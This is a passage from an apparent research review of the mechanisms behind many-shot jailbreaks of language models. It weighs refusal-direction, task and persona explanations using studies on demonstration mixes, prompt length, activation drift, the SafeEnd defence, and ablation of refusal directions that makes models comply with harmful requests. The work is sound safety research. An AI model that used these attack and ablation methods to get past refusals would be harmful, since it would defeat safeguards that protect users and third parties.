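A more careful version could still be true. The model may learn several things from the demonstrations at once, and the format may be much easier to learn than the willingness to answer harmful requests. The harmless demonstrations also used the format, so Llama's prompts contained 64 examples of "Answer:" but only 16, 32 or 48 of harmful compliance. On this view, format and compliance are separate tasks, and only compliance competes with refusal.

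Gemma showed nearly the reverse. Its compliance rose by 34 to 42 points compared with no demonstrations, depending on the mix, yet it began only 0.3% to 2.9% of its answers with "Answer:". It copied the agreeable phrase more often, but almost never in a refusal. Dai and Patel conclude that refusal in Gemma overrides everything the model learned from the prompt, whereas refusal in Llama does not affect the format. OLMo was in between, and copied the agreeable phrase in 15% to 18% of its refusals. GPT-OSS gave a standard refusal and hardly copied anything.

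Learning a format and losing refusal appear to be separable, but they still influence each other. Each seemed to occur without the other in one of the two models. This pattern, called a double dissociation, is normally good evidence for separate processes. The evidence is weaker here because the two halves come from different models, and Gemma may just have strong habits about how to begin an answer. The two behaviours are also not fully independent within one model. Using the agreeable phrase in the demonstrations raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo, and lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma.

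### Whether dilution points to a character

Dai and Patel suggest that harmless demonstrations reduce harmful compliance in Llama and Gemma because they reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. Most of these demonstrations came from a general chat dataset and had nothing to do with safety. The refusal-direction explanation does not obviously explain why ordinary chat should restore refusal of an unrelated harmful request. If the model were following a task rule such as "answer whatever the user asks", more examples of answering should increase harmful compliance. If the model is instead inferring who the assistant is, every ordinary exchange is evidence for the usual Assistant and should dilute the effect of the harmful demonstrations.

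Dilution could also have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve a character. The weights an attention head gives to earlier tokens add up to one, so harmless demonstrations can take weight away from harmful ones. If the model's task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations, as some researchers conjecture, the harmful ones would then contribute less to it.

This second explanation also differs in how far dilution should lower compliance. If harmless demonstrations only crowd out harmful ones, compliance should fall no further than its rate without demonstrations. In Llama, however, compliance with 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations was between 15.8% and 19.7% in three of the orderings, against 33.8% with no demonstrations. The harmless exchanges seem to have strengthened refusal, which favours the character explanation, although a harmful request may also just stand out more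 after a run of ordinary ones. In Gemma, the same mix left compliance between about 22% and 51%, depending on the order. This is no lower than its 22.4% rate without demonstrations, so crowding out would be enough to explain the Gemma result.

#### Harm of a kind the demonstrations left out

If the demonstrations change the model's character, the change should spread to topics they did not cover. Anil and colleagues tested this by asking Claude 2.0 for help with deception after demonstrations on other subjects. Demonstrations only about discrimination had no effect, but a mixture of every category except deception worked as well as the standard attack. They saw the same pattern in most of the other categories they tried.

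Narrow demonstrations about discrimination did not weaken refusal of deception. They should have done so if each harmful answer in the prompt lowered the same refusal direction for every later request. The refusal-direction explanation can still hold if different kinds of refusal have partly separate directions. The result is also somewhat surprising under the persona explanation, since an assistant that readily helps with discrimination seems unlikely to refuse to help with deception. The success of the diverse mixture fits a harmful character and a broad rule of answering any question equally well.

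To distinguish a broad rule from a character, the questions must be unrelated to the demonstrated behaviour. The insults and personality tests don't meet this requirement, because their final questions measured exactly what the demonstrations showed.

Research on fine-tuning suggests what to look for. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, had a judge score how "evil" such models' answers to 822 general questions were, and measured each question's distance from the training data in the original model's activations. The scores fell with distance, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead used a prompt to give models an evil persona,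 distance made no difference.

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona. They did not study demonstrations in a prompt, but the same measurement would be useful there. If harmful demonstrations act like small fine-tuning steps, as Chen and colleagues propose, their influence should fade as the final question becomes less related to them. If they instead make the model adopt a new persona, their influence should stay about the same. Demonstrations about discrimination did not transfer to deception, which seems to fit the first prediction better, but two topics are far too few to establish a trend.

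### Prompt length as a confound

Each added demonstration also lengthens the prompt, so a drop in refusals may partly reflect length rather than what the demonstrations contain. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that prompt length itself can weaken refusal, although they measured this mainly with an added instruction that already pushed models towards harmful answers. If length explains the drop, the curve shows that safety training holds up poorly in long contexts rather than that models learn from harmful examples, and none of the three explanations is needed.

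Changing the content of a prompt while keeping its length fixed separates the effects of the two. Dai and Patel came close to this by holding the total number of demonstrations constant and cutting each one to at most 2,000 characters. Compliance still rose with the share of harmful demonstrations. The trends were the same with their harmless rewrites, which they cut to 1,500 characters to match the lengths better. In their regression, adding harmless demonstrations to a fixed number of harmful ones made the prompts longer but lowered compliance in Llama and Gemma.

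Prompt length also has little effect on how safely most recent models respond to explicit harmful requests. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) placed such requests inside long, unrelated text as a control for a different attack. Across 15 models, the average share of safe responses was 100% with no added text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. But Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 72% and then 55%. A many-shot curve for a model like that would be nearly impossible to interpret without a control for length. By contrast, there is good evidence that the content of the demonstrations matters in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B.

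### Why different mechanisms can give the same count

Suppose a model's log-odds of refusing are s − m, where s is the strength of its refusal signal (for instance, a rescaled projection on r) and m is the combined push towards answering from a task or a character. With no demonstrations, let s = 4 and m = 0, so the model refuses 98% of harmful requests. After 64 demonstrations it refuses 27%, which corresponds to log-odds of −1. The refusal signal may have dropped from 4 to −1 while m stayed at 0, or m may have grown to 5 while s stayed at 4. Any other combination with s − m = −1 would produce the same refusal count.

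Testing more requests at each number of demonstrations would give a more precise estimate of s − m, but it wouldn't determine s or m separately. The coefficient β₁ in Dai and Patel's regression has the same limitation, because it describes how quickly the difference shrinks. Format copying and dilution give some information about what m might consist of, but they can't show whether s has changed.

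Even deliberately changing the character doesn't avoid this. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the text of several jailbreaks fixed and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The new system prompts gave the model an ordinary personality trait, such as conscientiousness, and did not mention safety. In Llama-2-7B, the conscientious persona raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%, but raised a second attack's by only 4 percentage points and left a third's unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, one persona lowered another attack's success rate from 54% to 2%.

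Judging by the counts, these are effects of character. But Park and colleagues also found that the personas had moved the activations along an axis related to refusal, and that the projection on this axis strongly predicted whether an attack would succeed. The personas may therefore have changed s, m or both. None of these attacks was a many-shot prompt, but a drop in refusals after harmful demonstrations is ambiguous in the same way until someone measures the activations.

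## Measurements of internal activations as demonstrations are added

The most direct evidence would be a curve of s(N), the projection of a fixed harmful request onto r, as the number of harmful demonstrations N grows. No published study appears to contain one. Chen and colleagues came closest by plotting how a fixed request drifts as N grows, but they didn't use r as an axis. Other researchers have measured projections onto r, but they lengthened a conversation or harmless text rather than increasing N. These results make it likely that s(N) falls, at least in small models, but they are much weaker evidence that harmful demonstrations in particular cause the fall.

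### The drift towards harmless prompts

Chen and colleagues first ran harmful and harmless prompts one at a time, with no demonstrations, and applied principal component analysis to the activations. This method finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. Keeping only the first two directions allows each activation to be plotted as a point in two dimensions. Harmful and harmless prompts fell in different regions of the plot.

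They then placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful request and plotted the activation of the prompt's last token on the same plane. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the points for one demonstration lay among the harmful prompts. With 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations, the centre of the cluster moved progressively closer to the harmless region, and with 16 the points formed a separate cluster entirely on the harmless side. Chen and colleagues interpret this as vector addition, in which every demonstration pushes the activation a little further in the same direction.

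The order of the clusters is unlikely to be noise, since it appeared in two models from different developers. The measurement also avoids a problem Kwon found when tracking a harm direction during an attack that forces the model's first words. The projection fell from 2.80 to 0.22 under the attack, but forcing an innocuous opening about a fun fact lowered it even more, to −0.82, so the projection mostly reflected which words were at the measured position. In the many-shot plot, the last token is the same at every N, so the change in its activation must come from the text before it.

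### What the plane leaves out

The refusal direction r need not lie in this plane. It is the difference between two means, whereas principal components follow variance from any source, including topic or style. Because harmful and harmless prompts separate on the plot, part of the difference between their means must lie in the plane, so r probably has a component there. The plot hides the rest. If u is the unit vector along the part of r in the plane and v the unit vector along the part at right angles to it, then

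h·r = a(h·u) + b(h·v), with a² + b² = 1

The plot shows only h·u. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, a drift of −5 in h·u lowers the projection onto r by 3 if nothing else changes. If h·v also rises by 3.75, the projection onto r stays the same.

Chen and colleagues write that such axes often align with a model's internal "safety vector", but they don't measure the alignment. They also don't report which layer they analyzed or the share of variance that the two components capture. That share can be small. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran a similar analysis on the last layer of Llama-3-8B. Two components captured 6.7% of the variance and barely separated harmful from harmless answers.

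Two dimensions are also too few to show the relevant directions separately. At layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, Zhong and Li compared r with their persona direction for compliance and with a third direction, which separates the default Assistant from other characters. The third direction had a cosine of 0.10 with the persona direction and −0.12 with r. Three nearly perpendicular directions can't lie in one plane, so a flat plot has to combine or omit some of them.

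The harmful-to-harmless axis may also mix recognition of harm with the decision to refuse, to a degree that could depend on the layer, which wasn't reported. *HARC* found that the directions for the two were entangled at layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27. The drift seems more likely to reflect a weaker tendency to refuse than weaker recognition of harm, since a prompt full of openly harmful text shouldn't make another harmful request look harmless. But the request might also stand out less as harmful among similar ones.

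#### Crossing to the harmless side without complying

The cluster crosses to the harmless side of the plot at 16 demonstrations, but Qwen2.5-7B still gave no harmful answer to most harmful requests at 32. With plain many-shot prompts, its highest reported attack success rates are 39.5% on HarmBench and 43.5% on AdvBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. The paper gives two conflicting HarmBench figures for 32 demonstrations (39.5% and 22.0%), but both are below half. Models answer nearly all harmless prompts, so a position on the harmless side of the plot does not seem to mean that the model treats the request as harmless.

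Differences in measurement may explain some of this gap. The plot follows a fixed request, which may have been easy to shift, while the success rate is an average over a benchmark and counts vague answers as failures. These differences would have to account for more than half of the requests, which seems like a lot. The paper gives no success rates for 1 to 16 demonstrations, the range over which Chen and colleagues measured the drift, so readers can't compare the drift with behaviour there.

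A model can also comply while the request's activations stay on the harmful side. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) divides the activations of a Llama and a Gemma chat model into regions, each built around one example prompt. Of the harmful prompts that the models answered, 75 of 78 in Llama and 32 of 34 in Gemma lay in regions that contained only harmful prompts. The regions still affect behaviour, since pushing activations at layer 14 from the harmful regions towards the harmless ones produced substantive answers to 29 of 32 harmful prompts in Llama and 28 of 32 in Gemma. Both rates are far higher than Qwen's 43.5%, which suggests that sixteen demonstrations move a request less completely than the flat plot implies.

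### Harmless text as a control

Chen and colleagues did not repeat the measurement with harmless demonstrations of the same length. This is probably the most important gap in their experiment, because long harmless text can weaken the refusal signal without any demonstrations. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured the projection onto r at the last input token in Qwen3-14B. For harmful requests, the projection fell, mostly in the later layers, as the harmless text in the context grew from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. It hardly changed for harmless requests. Some decline in s(N) would therefore be unsurprising even with harmless demonstrations. The decline from length may be modest over the range of the drift plot, though, since sixteen demonstrations usually take up far fewer than 47,000 tokens.

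A very short harmless context has little effect. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a steering method with a gate that opens when the last token's activation aligns with refusal. The gate opened for 93.0% of harmful requests on their own and for 89.5% after one harmless exchange on a related topic. This result is weak evidence about the effect of 16 exchanges, let alone 256.

Dai and Patel found that adding harmless demonstrations to harmful ones made Llama-3.1-8B refuse more often. If the projection onto r drives refusal in that model, then in a proper control, harmless demonstrations should raise s(N), or at least slow its fall. If s(N) fell just as fast while refusals increased, the projection would be a poor predictor of refusal in long prompts, and its drift would matter much less.

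The format of the demonstrations is a second reason to want this control. Chen and colleagues chose demonstrations whose questions all opened the same way and whose answers had the same layout, to keep their evaluation consistent. Epifantsev and colleagues found that requiring a particular answer format can lower alignment with r in Llama-3.1-8B even with no harmful demonstrations in the prompt. In Qwen3-8B the difference had the same sign but was close to zero and was based on few refused questions, so the effect may not be general. Harmless demonstrations with the same question opening and answer layout would control for both length and format.

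Other kinds of jailbreak also cause the drift. In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied seven kinds, none of them many-shot, to five models and found that they shifted the activations of harmful prompts towards those of safe ones. They trained probes (small classifiers that read activations) to tell safe prompts from harmful ones, and the jailbreaks made these probes misclassify harmful prompts. If methods as different as optimised strings of characters and fictional scenarios all produce the shift, it could be how most jailbreaks work, or it could equally be a sign that the model is about to comply, for whatever reason.

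### Projections measured turn by turn

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, come closest to measuring a curve of s(N). They studied multi-turn jailbreaks and projected the activations of Llama-3-8B onto the refusal direction as Arditi and colleagues define it. At the final layer, the projection was 2.35 for the original harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third.

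They describe this as a steady decay, in which the model's own compliant answers progressively move it away from refusal. But the fall looks abrupt, since 94% of it came in the first turn and the remaining 6% over the next two. The first turn also gave the model a role and a softer wording of the request, and either could have lowered the projection before any compliant answers had accumulated. The role is the more interesting possibility, since it would mean that a change of character can act through r. Li, Zhang and colleagues also report that assigning a role tends to shift the model's internal state abruptly. Chen and colleagues saw gradual movement instead, though the two experiments used different axes and very different prompts.

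The later turns affected behaviour even though they barely moved the projection. In the same model, removing the conversation history lowered the rate of harmful outcomes by 25.5 percentage points, while removing the role lowered it by 17.8 points. The history must therefore have an effect that the final-layer projection mostly misses. It might act on another direction, or on r at another depth. For direct harmful requests, the projection peaked around layer 12, far from the final layer.

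Other evidence suggests that measuring one layer is not enough. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) used 40 matched pairs of malicious and benign prompts to find which activations could induce a refusal. At later tokens, the effective activations lay in deeper layers. A study that records s(N) at one layer and one token could therefore miss a refusal signal that survives elsewhere, or report a collapse at a location that no longer affects refusal.

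Li, Zhang and colleagues note that ordinary multi-turn conversations, such as technical discussions and creative writing, also have low projections onto r, and they advise against monitoring for jailbreaks with a threshold on this projection alone. Part of the fall in s(N) for many-shot prompts may therefore occur with any request in the middle of a long exchange.

#### The same answer after more conversation

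Bullwinkel and colleagues measured activations on the answer instead of the request. They studied Crescendo, a jailbreak that opens with innocuous questions and approaches the harmful topic over several turns. They kept the wording of the final harmful answer fixed and varied how many of the preceding turns they included in the context. Probes classified each token of that answer as harmful or benign from its activation. The probes were more than 99% accurate on single exchanges left out of their training data.

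As the model saw more of the conversation, the probes labelled fewer tokens of the same answer as harmful. The sharpest drop usually came with the first added turn. The trend appeared in Llama-3-8B and in a version with extra training against jailbreaks. The evidence comes from only five conversations, one of which lacked the sharp first drop. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that the probes may have detected some difference other than harmfulness between their training data and these conversations.

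Their explanation is that no single prompt in such a conversation is openly harmful, so the model's activations never leave the benign region. This can't explain a drift under many-shot prompts, in which every exchange is openly harmful. If both kinds of context do move activations the same way, the shared axis probably has more to do with how the model will respond than with how harmful the text is, which would support the refusal-direction explanation. But the two studies used different axes, layers and tokens, so the movements may have little in common.

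In one control, they put the whole earlier conversation into a single user message, without the markers that identify the assistant's turns, and the probe results were nearly identical. The shift therefore doesn't depend on the model treating the earlier answers as its own. Similarly, Anil and colleagues found that relabelling the speakers hardly changed the slope of the many-shot curve. The control result counts against a version of the persona explanation in which the model infers its character from its own earlier answers, but not against a version in which any text about a compliant character is enough.

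### The drift as implicit fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues explain the drift by comparing demonstrations to training examples. In ordinary fine-tuning on N harmful examples, gradient descent changes the weights θ to

θ − α Σ ∇Lᵢ

Here Lᵢ is the loss on example i, which is low when the model finds the harmful answer probable. The gradient ∇Lᵢ is the change in the weights that would raise this loss fastest, α is the learning rate, and the sum runs over all N examples. A prompt leaves the weights alone. Chen and colleagues propose that it nevertheless changes the activation Z(x) of the final request x as a small training step would:

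Z*(x) ≈ Z(x) − (η/N) Σ ∇Z(x) ∇Lᵢ

The gradient ∇Z(x) describes how the activation responds to small changes in the weights, and η is an effective step size. Each demonstration contributes the shift that training on it would cause. The formula is first-order, so it ignores terms in η² and higher and holds only for small steps.

Chen and colleagues assume the main conclusion of their derivation. They define Z* as the activation after a gradient step and expand it, which shows what follows if a prompt acts like such a step. To link prompts to weight changes, they use an existing result that the effect of context on an MLP layer is equivalent to a change in that layer's weights. This equivalence holds, but it is very general. For example, if a layer multiplies its input by 3 and the context raises the input from 2 to 4, the output rises from 6 to 12. A weight of 6 with the original input of 2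 would also give 12. The same arithmetic works for a list of French translations or a poem, so the equivalence can't show that the weight change resembles training on harmful answers.

A direct test would be to fine-tune the model briefly on the same N demonstrations, record how the activation of x shifts, and compare that with the shift the prompt causes. A high cosine similarity between the two shifts, well above the similarity for fine-tuning on unrelated examples, would be good evidence for the account. Chen and colleagues do not report this comparison.

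#### An average need not grow

The factor 1/N turns the sum into an average, which doesn't generally grow as more examples are added. If training on any one demonstration would move the activation 3 units towards the harmless side, the formula predicts the same 3-unit shift for sixteen demonstrations as for one. With varied demonstrations, the clusters should become tighter as N grows, but their centres should stay in the same place. Chen and colleagues instead observed the centres moving, which the formula was supposed to explain.

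Dividing by N keeps the predicted shift small, but it also stops the shift from growing as demonstrations are added. Their equation for real fine-tuning has no 1/N. Using the plain sum in both places would restore the growth and predict a shift of 48 units for sixteen demonstrations. But it would also predict 768 units for 256 demonstrations, and a first-order approximation is not reliable for steps that large.

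Letting η increase with N would also restore the growth, perhaps because a larger block of demonstrations receives a larger share of the model's attention. This is plausible, but the formula doesn't explain why the step size would increase. Ackerman and Panickssery replicated the power law of Anil and colleagues in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models in the drift plot. The effect on behaviour therefore does grow with N, and the account needs some source of growth that the 1/N version lacks.

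### A refusal example after the request

The fine-tuning account suggested a defence to Chen and colleagues. If harmful demonstrations act as harmful training steps, a demonstration of refusal should act as a step back. Their method, SafeEnd, adds one fixed example of a harmful request and a refusal after the user's final request. They write the resulting shift of the request's activation as the sum of a harmful part and a safe part:

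ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

The second term must be zero in a model of this kind. Language models that generate text are causal transformers, whose attention heads read only from the current token and earlier ones, so text placed after the request can't change the activations of the request's own tokens. SafeEnd can change only the activations of later tokens, which are those of the added example and those that lead into the answer. The defence may work well, but not by restoring the request's original activations.

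Its dependence on position supports this. The attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B follow the same pattern on both benchmarks.

| Position of the refusal example | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Middle of the demonstrations | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the final request | 4.2% | 4.5% |

A refusal at the start or in the middle comes before the request and can change its activations, which makes a corrective step on x possible. These two positions gave the weakest protection, while the position that can't affect x gave the strongest. The sum and the average in the fine-tuning formula both ignore order, so neither predicts a difference between the start and the middle.

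A refusal example's position in the prompt seems to matter far more than how strong a training signal it would provide. Chen and colleagues argue that one refusal can outweigh many harmful demonstrations because safety training concentrated refusals in a small region, which gives the refusal example an unusually large gradient. But the example is the same in every row of the table, and it lowers attack success on HarmBench by only 5.5 points when placed at the start of the prompt. An earlier defence that inserts ten safety examples left the success rate at 55.0%.

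Tests on harmless prompts suggest that a final refusal doesn't make the model refuse everything. With SafeEnd, Llama's refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that look dangerous, and from 8.0% to 8.4% on OKTest, a similar set. The model must still be using the content of the request. However, the paper doesn't mention putting harmful demonstrations before these harmless prompts, so it is unclear whether the model would remain as selective after a many-shot attack.

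SafeEnd also reduced attack success to 0.0% for Crescendo and another multi-turn attack on every model tested. These attacks don't rely on a block of harmful question-and-answer pairs, so there is no matching set of training steps to cancel. A recent refusal apparently has a broad effect on what a model does next. Li, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that inserting a refusal anywhere in a conversation reduced compliance, and that one of the positions with the strongest effect was late in the conversation. All three explanations are compatible with these results, because a refusal just before the answer could strengthen the refusal signal at later tokens, change the task or move the model back toward its usual character. Measuring the projection onto r at the tokens just before the answer, with and without the added example, would be a first step toward distinguishing them.

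### Projections across personas

Park and colleagues report the closest link between an internal projection and attack success. Their main analysis tested Llama-2-13B under six conditions, the default system prompt and five personality descriptions. Across conditions, the mean projection correlated with the attack success rate at 0.94. In the appendix, the correlations range from 0.95 to 0.98 across three layers, and a smaller Llama-2 model reaches 0.98. The p-values match a calculation over five conditions rather than six, so each correlation apparently rests on only five points.

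Park and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the jailbreak would succeed, and used its weights as the axis. The training data were 300 activations, from 50 requests in each of the six conditions. A higher projection onto the axis means that success is more likely. They call the axis refusal-related, but it is not r, because they did not obtain it by subtracting harmless activations from harmful ones.

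Because the classifier worked very well, a strong correlation across conditions was almost guaranteed. Suppose successful attempts have an average projection of 2 and failed ones an average of −2, whatever the personality. A condition in which 6% of attacks succeed then has a mean projection of −1.76, and one in which 38% succeed has a mean of −0.48. Mean projection rises linearly with the success rate, so the correlation is 1. Any axis that separates successes from failures would give this result, whether it encodes refusal, character or the model's confidence about its next word. Park and colleagues used cross-validation, which protects against memorising individual examples but does not prevent this correlation.

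The test on new prompts is more informative. Park and colleagues applied the axis from the personality prompts to 15 roles that users had shared online, such as tutor or data analyst, and the correlation dropped to 0.61. The axis still predicted individual outcomes fairly well, so something it captures carries over to new roles, but it explains only about 37% of the variation in success between them. The researchers suggest that the classifier may also have learned features of this family of prompts, and they don't claim that the axis causes anything.

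Even a perfect correlation with r would not separate refusal from character in this design, because the system prompts changed the character and any change in the activations resulted from that. One personality might weaken refusal by lowering the projection onto r. Another might leave that projection unchanged and block refusal downstream, as the compliance persona of Zhong and Li appears to do. In either case, a classifier trained only on outcomes would find an axis that tracks attack success. Comparing that axis with r and with a persona direction would help distinguish these cases. Without a jailbreak, the attack success rate was 0% in every condition, so the personalities removed refusal only in combination with an attack.

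Many-shot experiments have a worse version of this problem because they usually vary only N. As N rises, the prompt gets longer, the format becomes more established, evidence for a compliant character accumulates, and refusals decline. Any quantity that changes steadily with N, including the number of tokens in the prompt, will correlate strongly with the loss of refusal. A published curve of s(N) would be useful, especially beside curves for harmless demonstrations and for a persona direction. But it would be a correlation across a handful of values of N, so it could not replace the restoration test.

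## Experiments that remove or restore the refusal direction

Interventions change the projection without changing the prompt, so they can show whether a lower projection causes a loss of refusal. The published experiments show how much refusal depends on r, which limits how much of the loss of refusal a change in s(N) could explain. They used short prompts, so they don't show how harmful demonstrations affect r.

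### Removing and adding the direction in 13 models

The claim that one direction controls refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues. They studied 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. To choose r, they scored candidate directions on 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions from a separate validation set, and rejected those that changed the model's other behaviour too much.

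Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the refusal direction r at every layer and token sharply reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers. Adding r at the layer it came from made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

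They also measured attack success rates on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, for six of the models.

| Model | Intact, default system prompt | r removed, default system prompt | r removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
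| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |

Llama-2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, and Arditi and colleagues speculate that the models still followed this instruction after r was removed. If so, text in a prompt can change the rate of harmful answers by more than 50 percentage points without acting through r. The system prompt made answers safer, but harmful demonstrations might make them more harmful in a similar way.

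Preliminary tests suggested that removing the refusal direction, r, did not change the models' chat personality. So a model can probably stop refusing without becoming a different character, which must be true if the refusal-direction explanation is correct.

Arditi and colleagues, and later *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), found that some adversarial inputs suppress the refusal direction, r. Arditi and colleagues also showed that removing r is often enough to stop a model refusing. But they did not test long prompts of demonstrations, so their experiments leave open whether harmful demonstrations remove r.

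### Whether one direction is enough

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and removing it made the model answer harmful requests while behaving normally on harmless ones.

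In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families, the optimised directions removed refusal about as well as the difference-in-means direction r did, with fewer side effects. Removing r from Qwen2.5-14B lowered its TruthfulQA score from 70.8 to 63.3, while removing the optimised direction lowered it only to 67.9. r therefore seems to include some components that refusal doesn't need.

They then looked for whole regions of directions with both properties. A *concept cone* is the set of all combinations

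λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

where b₁ to bₖ are perpendicular unit vectors. With two vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with several dimensions in which every direction controls refusal, so r is one of infinitely many possible choices.

They also found that removing one direction at an early layer can change how strongly the model represents a perpendicular direction later on, because later layers compute new values from everything in the residual stream. They call two directions *representationally independent* when interventions on one leave the other unchanged, and found several such directions for refusal. For the same reason, the restoration test leaves everything perpendicular to r unchanged only at the layer of the edit, and those other parts of the activations may change in later layers.

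#### The Qwen3 result

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) tested whether removing one direction is enough to suppress refusal in newer models. Its method trains a classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts by their activations, then finds the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench requests with no jailbreak.

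| Model | Intact | Difference in means removed | 1 classifier direction removed | 3 removed | 5 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |

Winninger concludes that removing one direction is enough in the smaller Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. This somewhat overstates the result for the 4B model, which still gave no harmful answer to about half of the requests, but removing one direction clearly failed in the 8B and 14B models. The optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues did little better in the 8B model, reaching 23% with one direction and 34% with five.

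Size alone is unlikely to explain this, because removing one direction gave a 78% success rate in the older Qwen 72B and 65% in Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen3 models write long chains of reasoning before answering, which may give them more opportunities to refuse. They were also trained differently, and Winninger tested no other family of reasoning models.

The 14B result is harder to interpret because refusal may depend on more than five directions in that model, or the method may not have found the right ones. The method also removes only the leading direction completely and the others in part, so it removes the equivalent of fewer than five. The 14B model's score on a general-knowledge test also fell, for reasons Winninger could not explain. The experiment is good evidence that a single direction leaves out much of refusal in the larger Qwen3 models, but weak evidence that a small number of directions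 can account for it.

The extra directions also did poorly when Winninger added them to harmless requests in Qwen3-8B. The leading direction caused refusals. The second caused some refusals but soon made the output nonsensical, and the other three had little or no effect. Most of the extra directions would not count as refusal directions under Wollschläger and colleagues' definition.

Most many-shot measurements so far come from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen2.5-7B, r is a reasonable though incomplete measure of refusal, and Arditi and colleagues' success with Llama-3 8B suggests the same is true for Llama-3.1-8B. In a recent reasoning model, s(N) could miss most of what matters for refusal. Some researchers have trained several refusal directions as a defence because of the same concern.

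### How a partial measure distorts the curve

Suppose the model refuses when x + y is above 6, where x and y are two perpendicular components of the activation. A harmful request on its own gives x = 4 and y = 4, so the model refuses. A researcher who knows only about x records its value as s(N).

If harmful demonstrations lower y to 1 and leave x at 4, the sum is 5 and the model does not refuse, but the measured projection has not changed. The researcher would take this as strong evidence that the demonstrations bypass the refusal signal, when they have weakened it. If the demonstrations instead lower x to 1 and raise y to 6, the sum is 7 and the model still refuses, even though the measured projection has fallen sharply.

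A direction halfway between the two components would fix this example, because its projection rises and falls with x + y. But no single direction could represent a rule that the model refuses whenever x or y is above 3. Under that rule, removing x would leave y at 4, so the model would still refuse, much as Qwen3-8B usually did after one direction was removed.

The restoration test can include several directions. If b₁ to bₖ are perpendicular unit vectors and sᵢ(N) is the projection onto bᵢ after N demonstrations, the edit becomes

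h′ = h + Σ (sᵢ(0) − sᵢ(N)) bᵢ

Restoring k directions instead of one reduces the risk of missing part of the refusal signal, but the return of refusal is weaker evidence when k is larger. Restoring all 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B would put back the activation from the run without demonstrations, and refusal might return whichever explanation was right. Restoring the same number of random directions would be a useful control.

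### How much one projection controls

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, an October 2026 study, measures how much a single projection controls a model's behavior. It did not test many-shot prompts. Its models have a context of 2,048 tokens, and the researchers dropped every prompt that left no room for a 512-token answer. The study therefore can't show whether models that are easier to change by ablation are also more vulnerable to many demonstrations, and no other published work appears to have compared these two properties across training runs.

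The study tested ablation across training runs in twelve models with 1 billion parameters each. The models came from three pretraining runs on the same data, each followed by the same safety training with four random seeds. They complied with 22% to 30% of plain harmful requests before ablation, and with 80% to 98% after the researchers removed each model's own best refusal direction. In the three models where the researchers also tried removing a random direction, compliance changed by at most 2.5 percentage points.

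A refusal direction taken directly from another run was almost perpendicular to the model's own, and removing it had almost no effect. The researchers then rotated it with a map that aligned the two models' activations. On average, removing the rotated direction raised compliance by 90% as much as removing the model's own direction did, although it fell short of the study's success criterion in one of the twelve models. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, report similar transfers between models with different architectures in all six pairings they tried. Refusal thus seems to have a similar structure in different models, but raw projections from two models are not comparable.

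#### A slope instead of a switch

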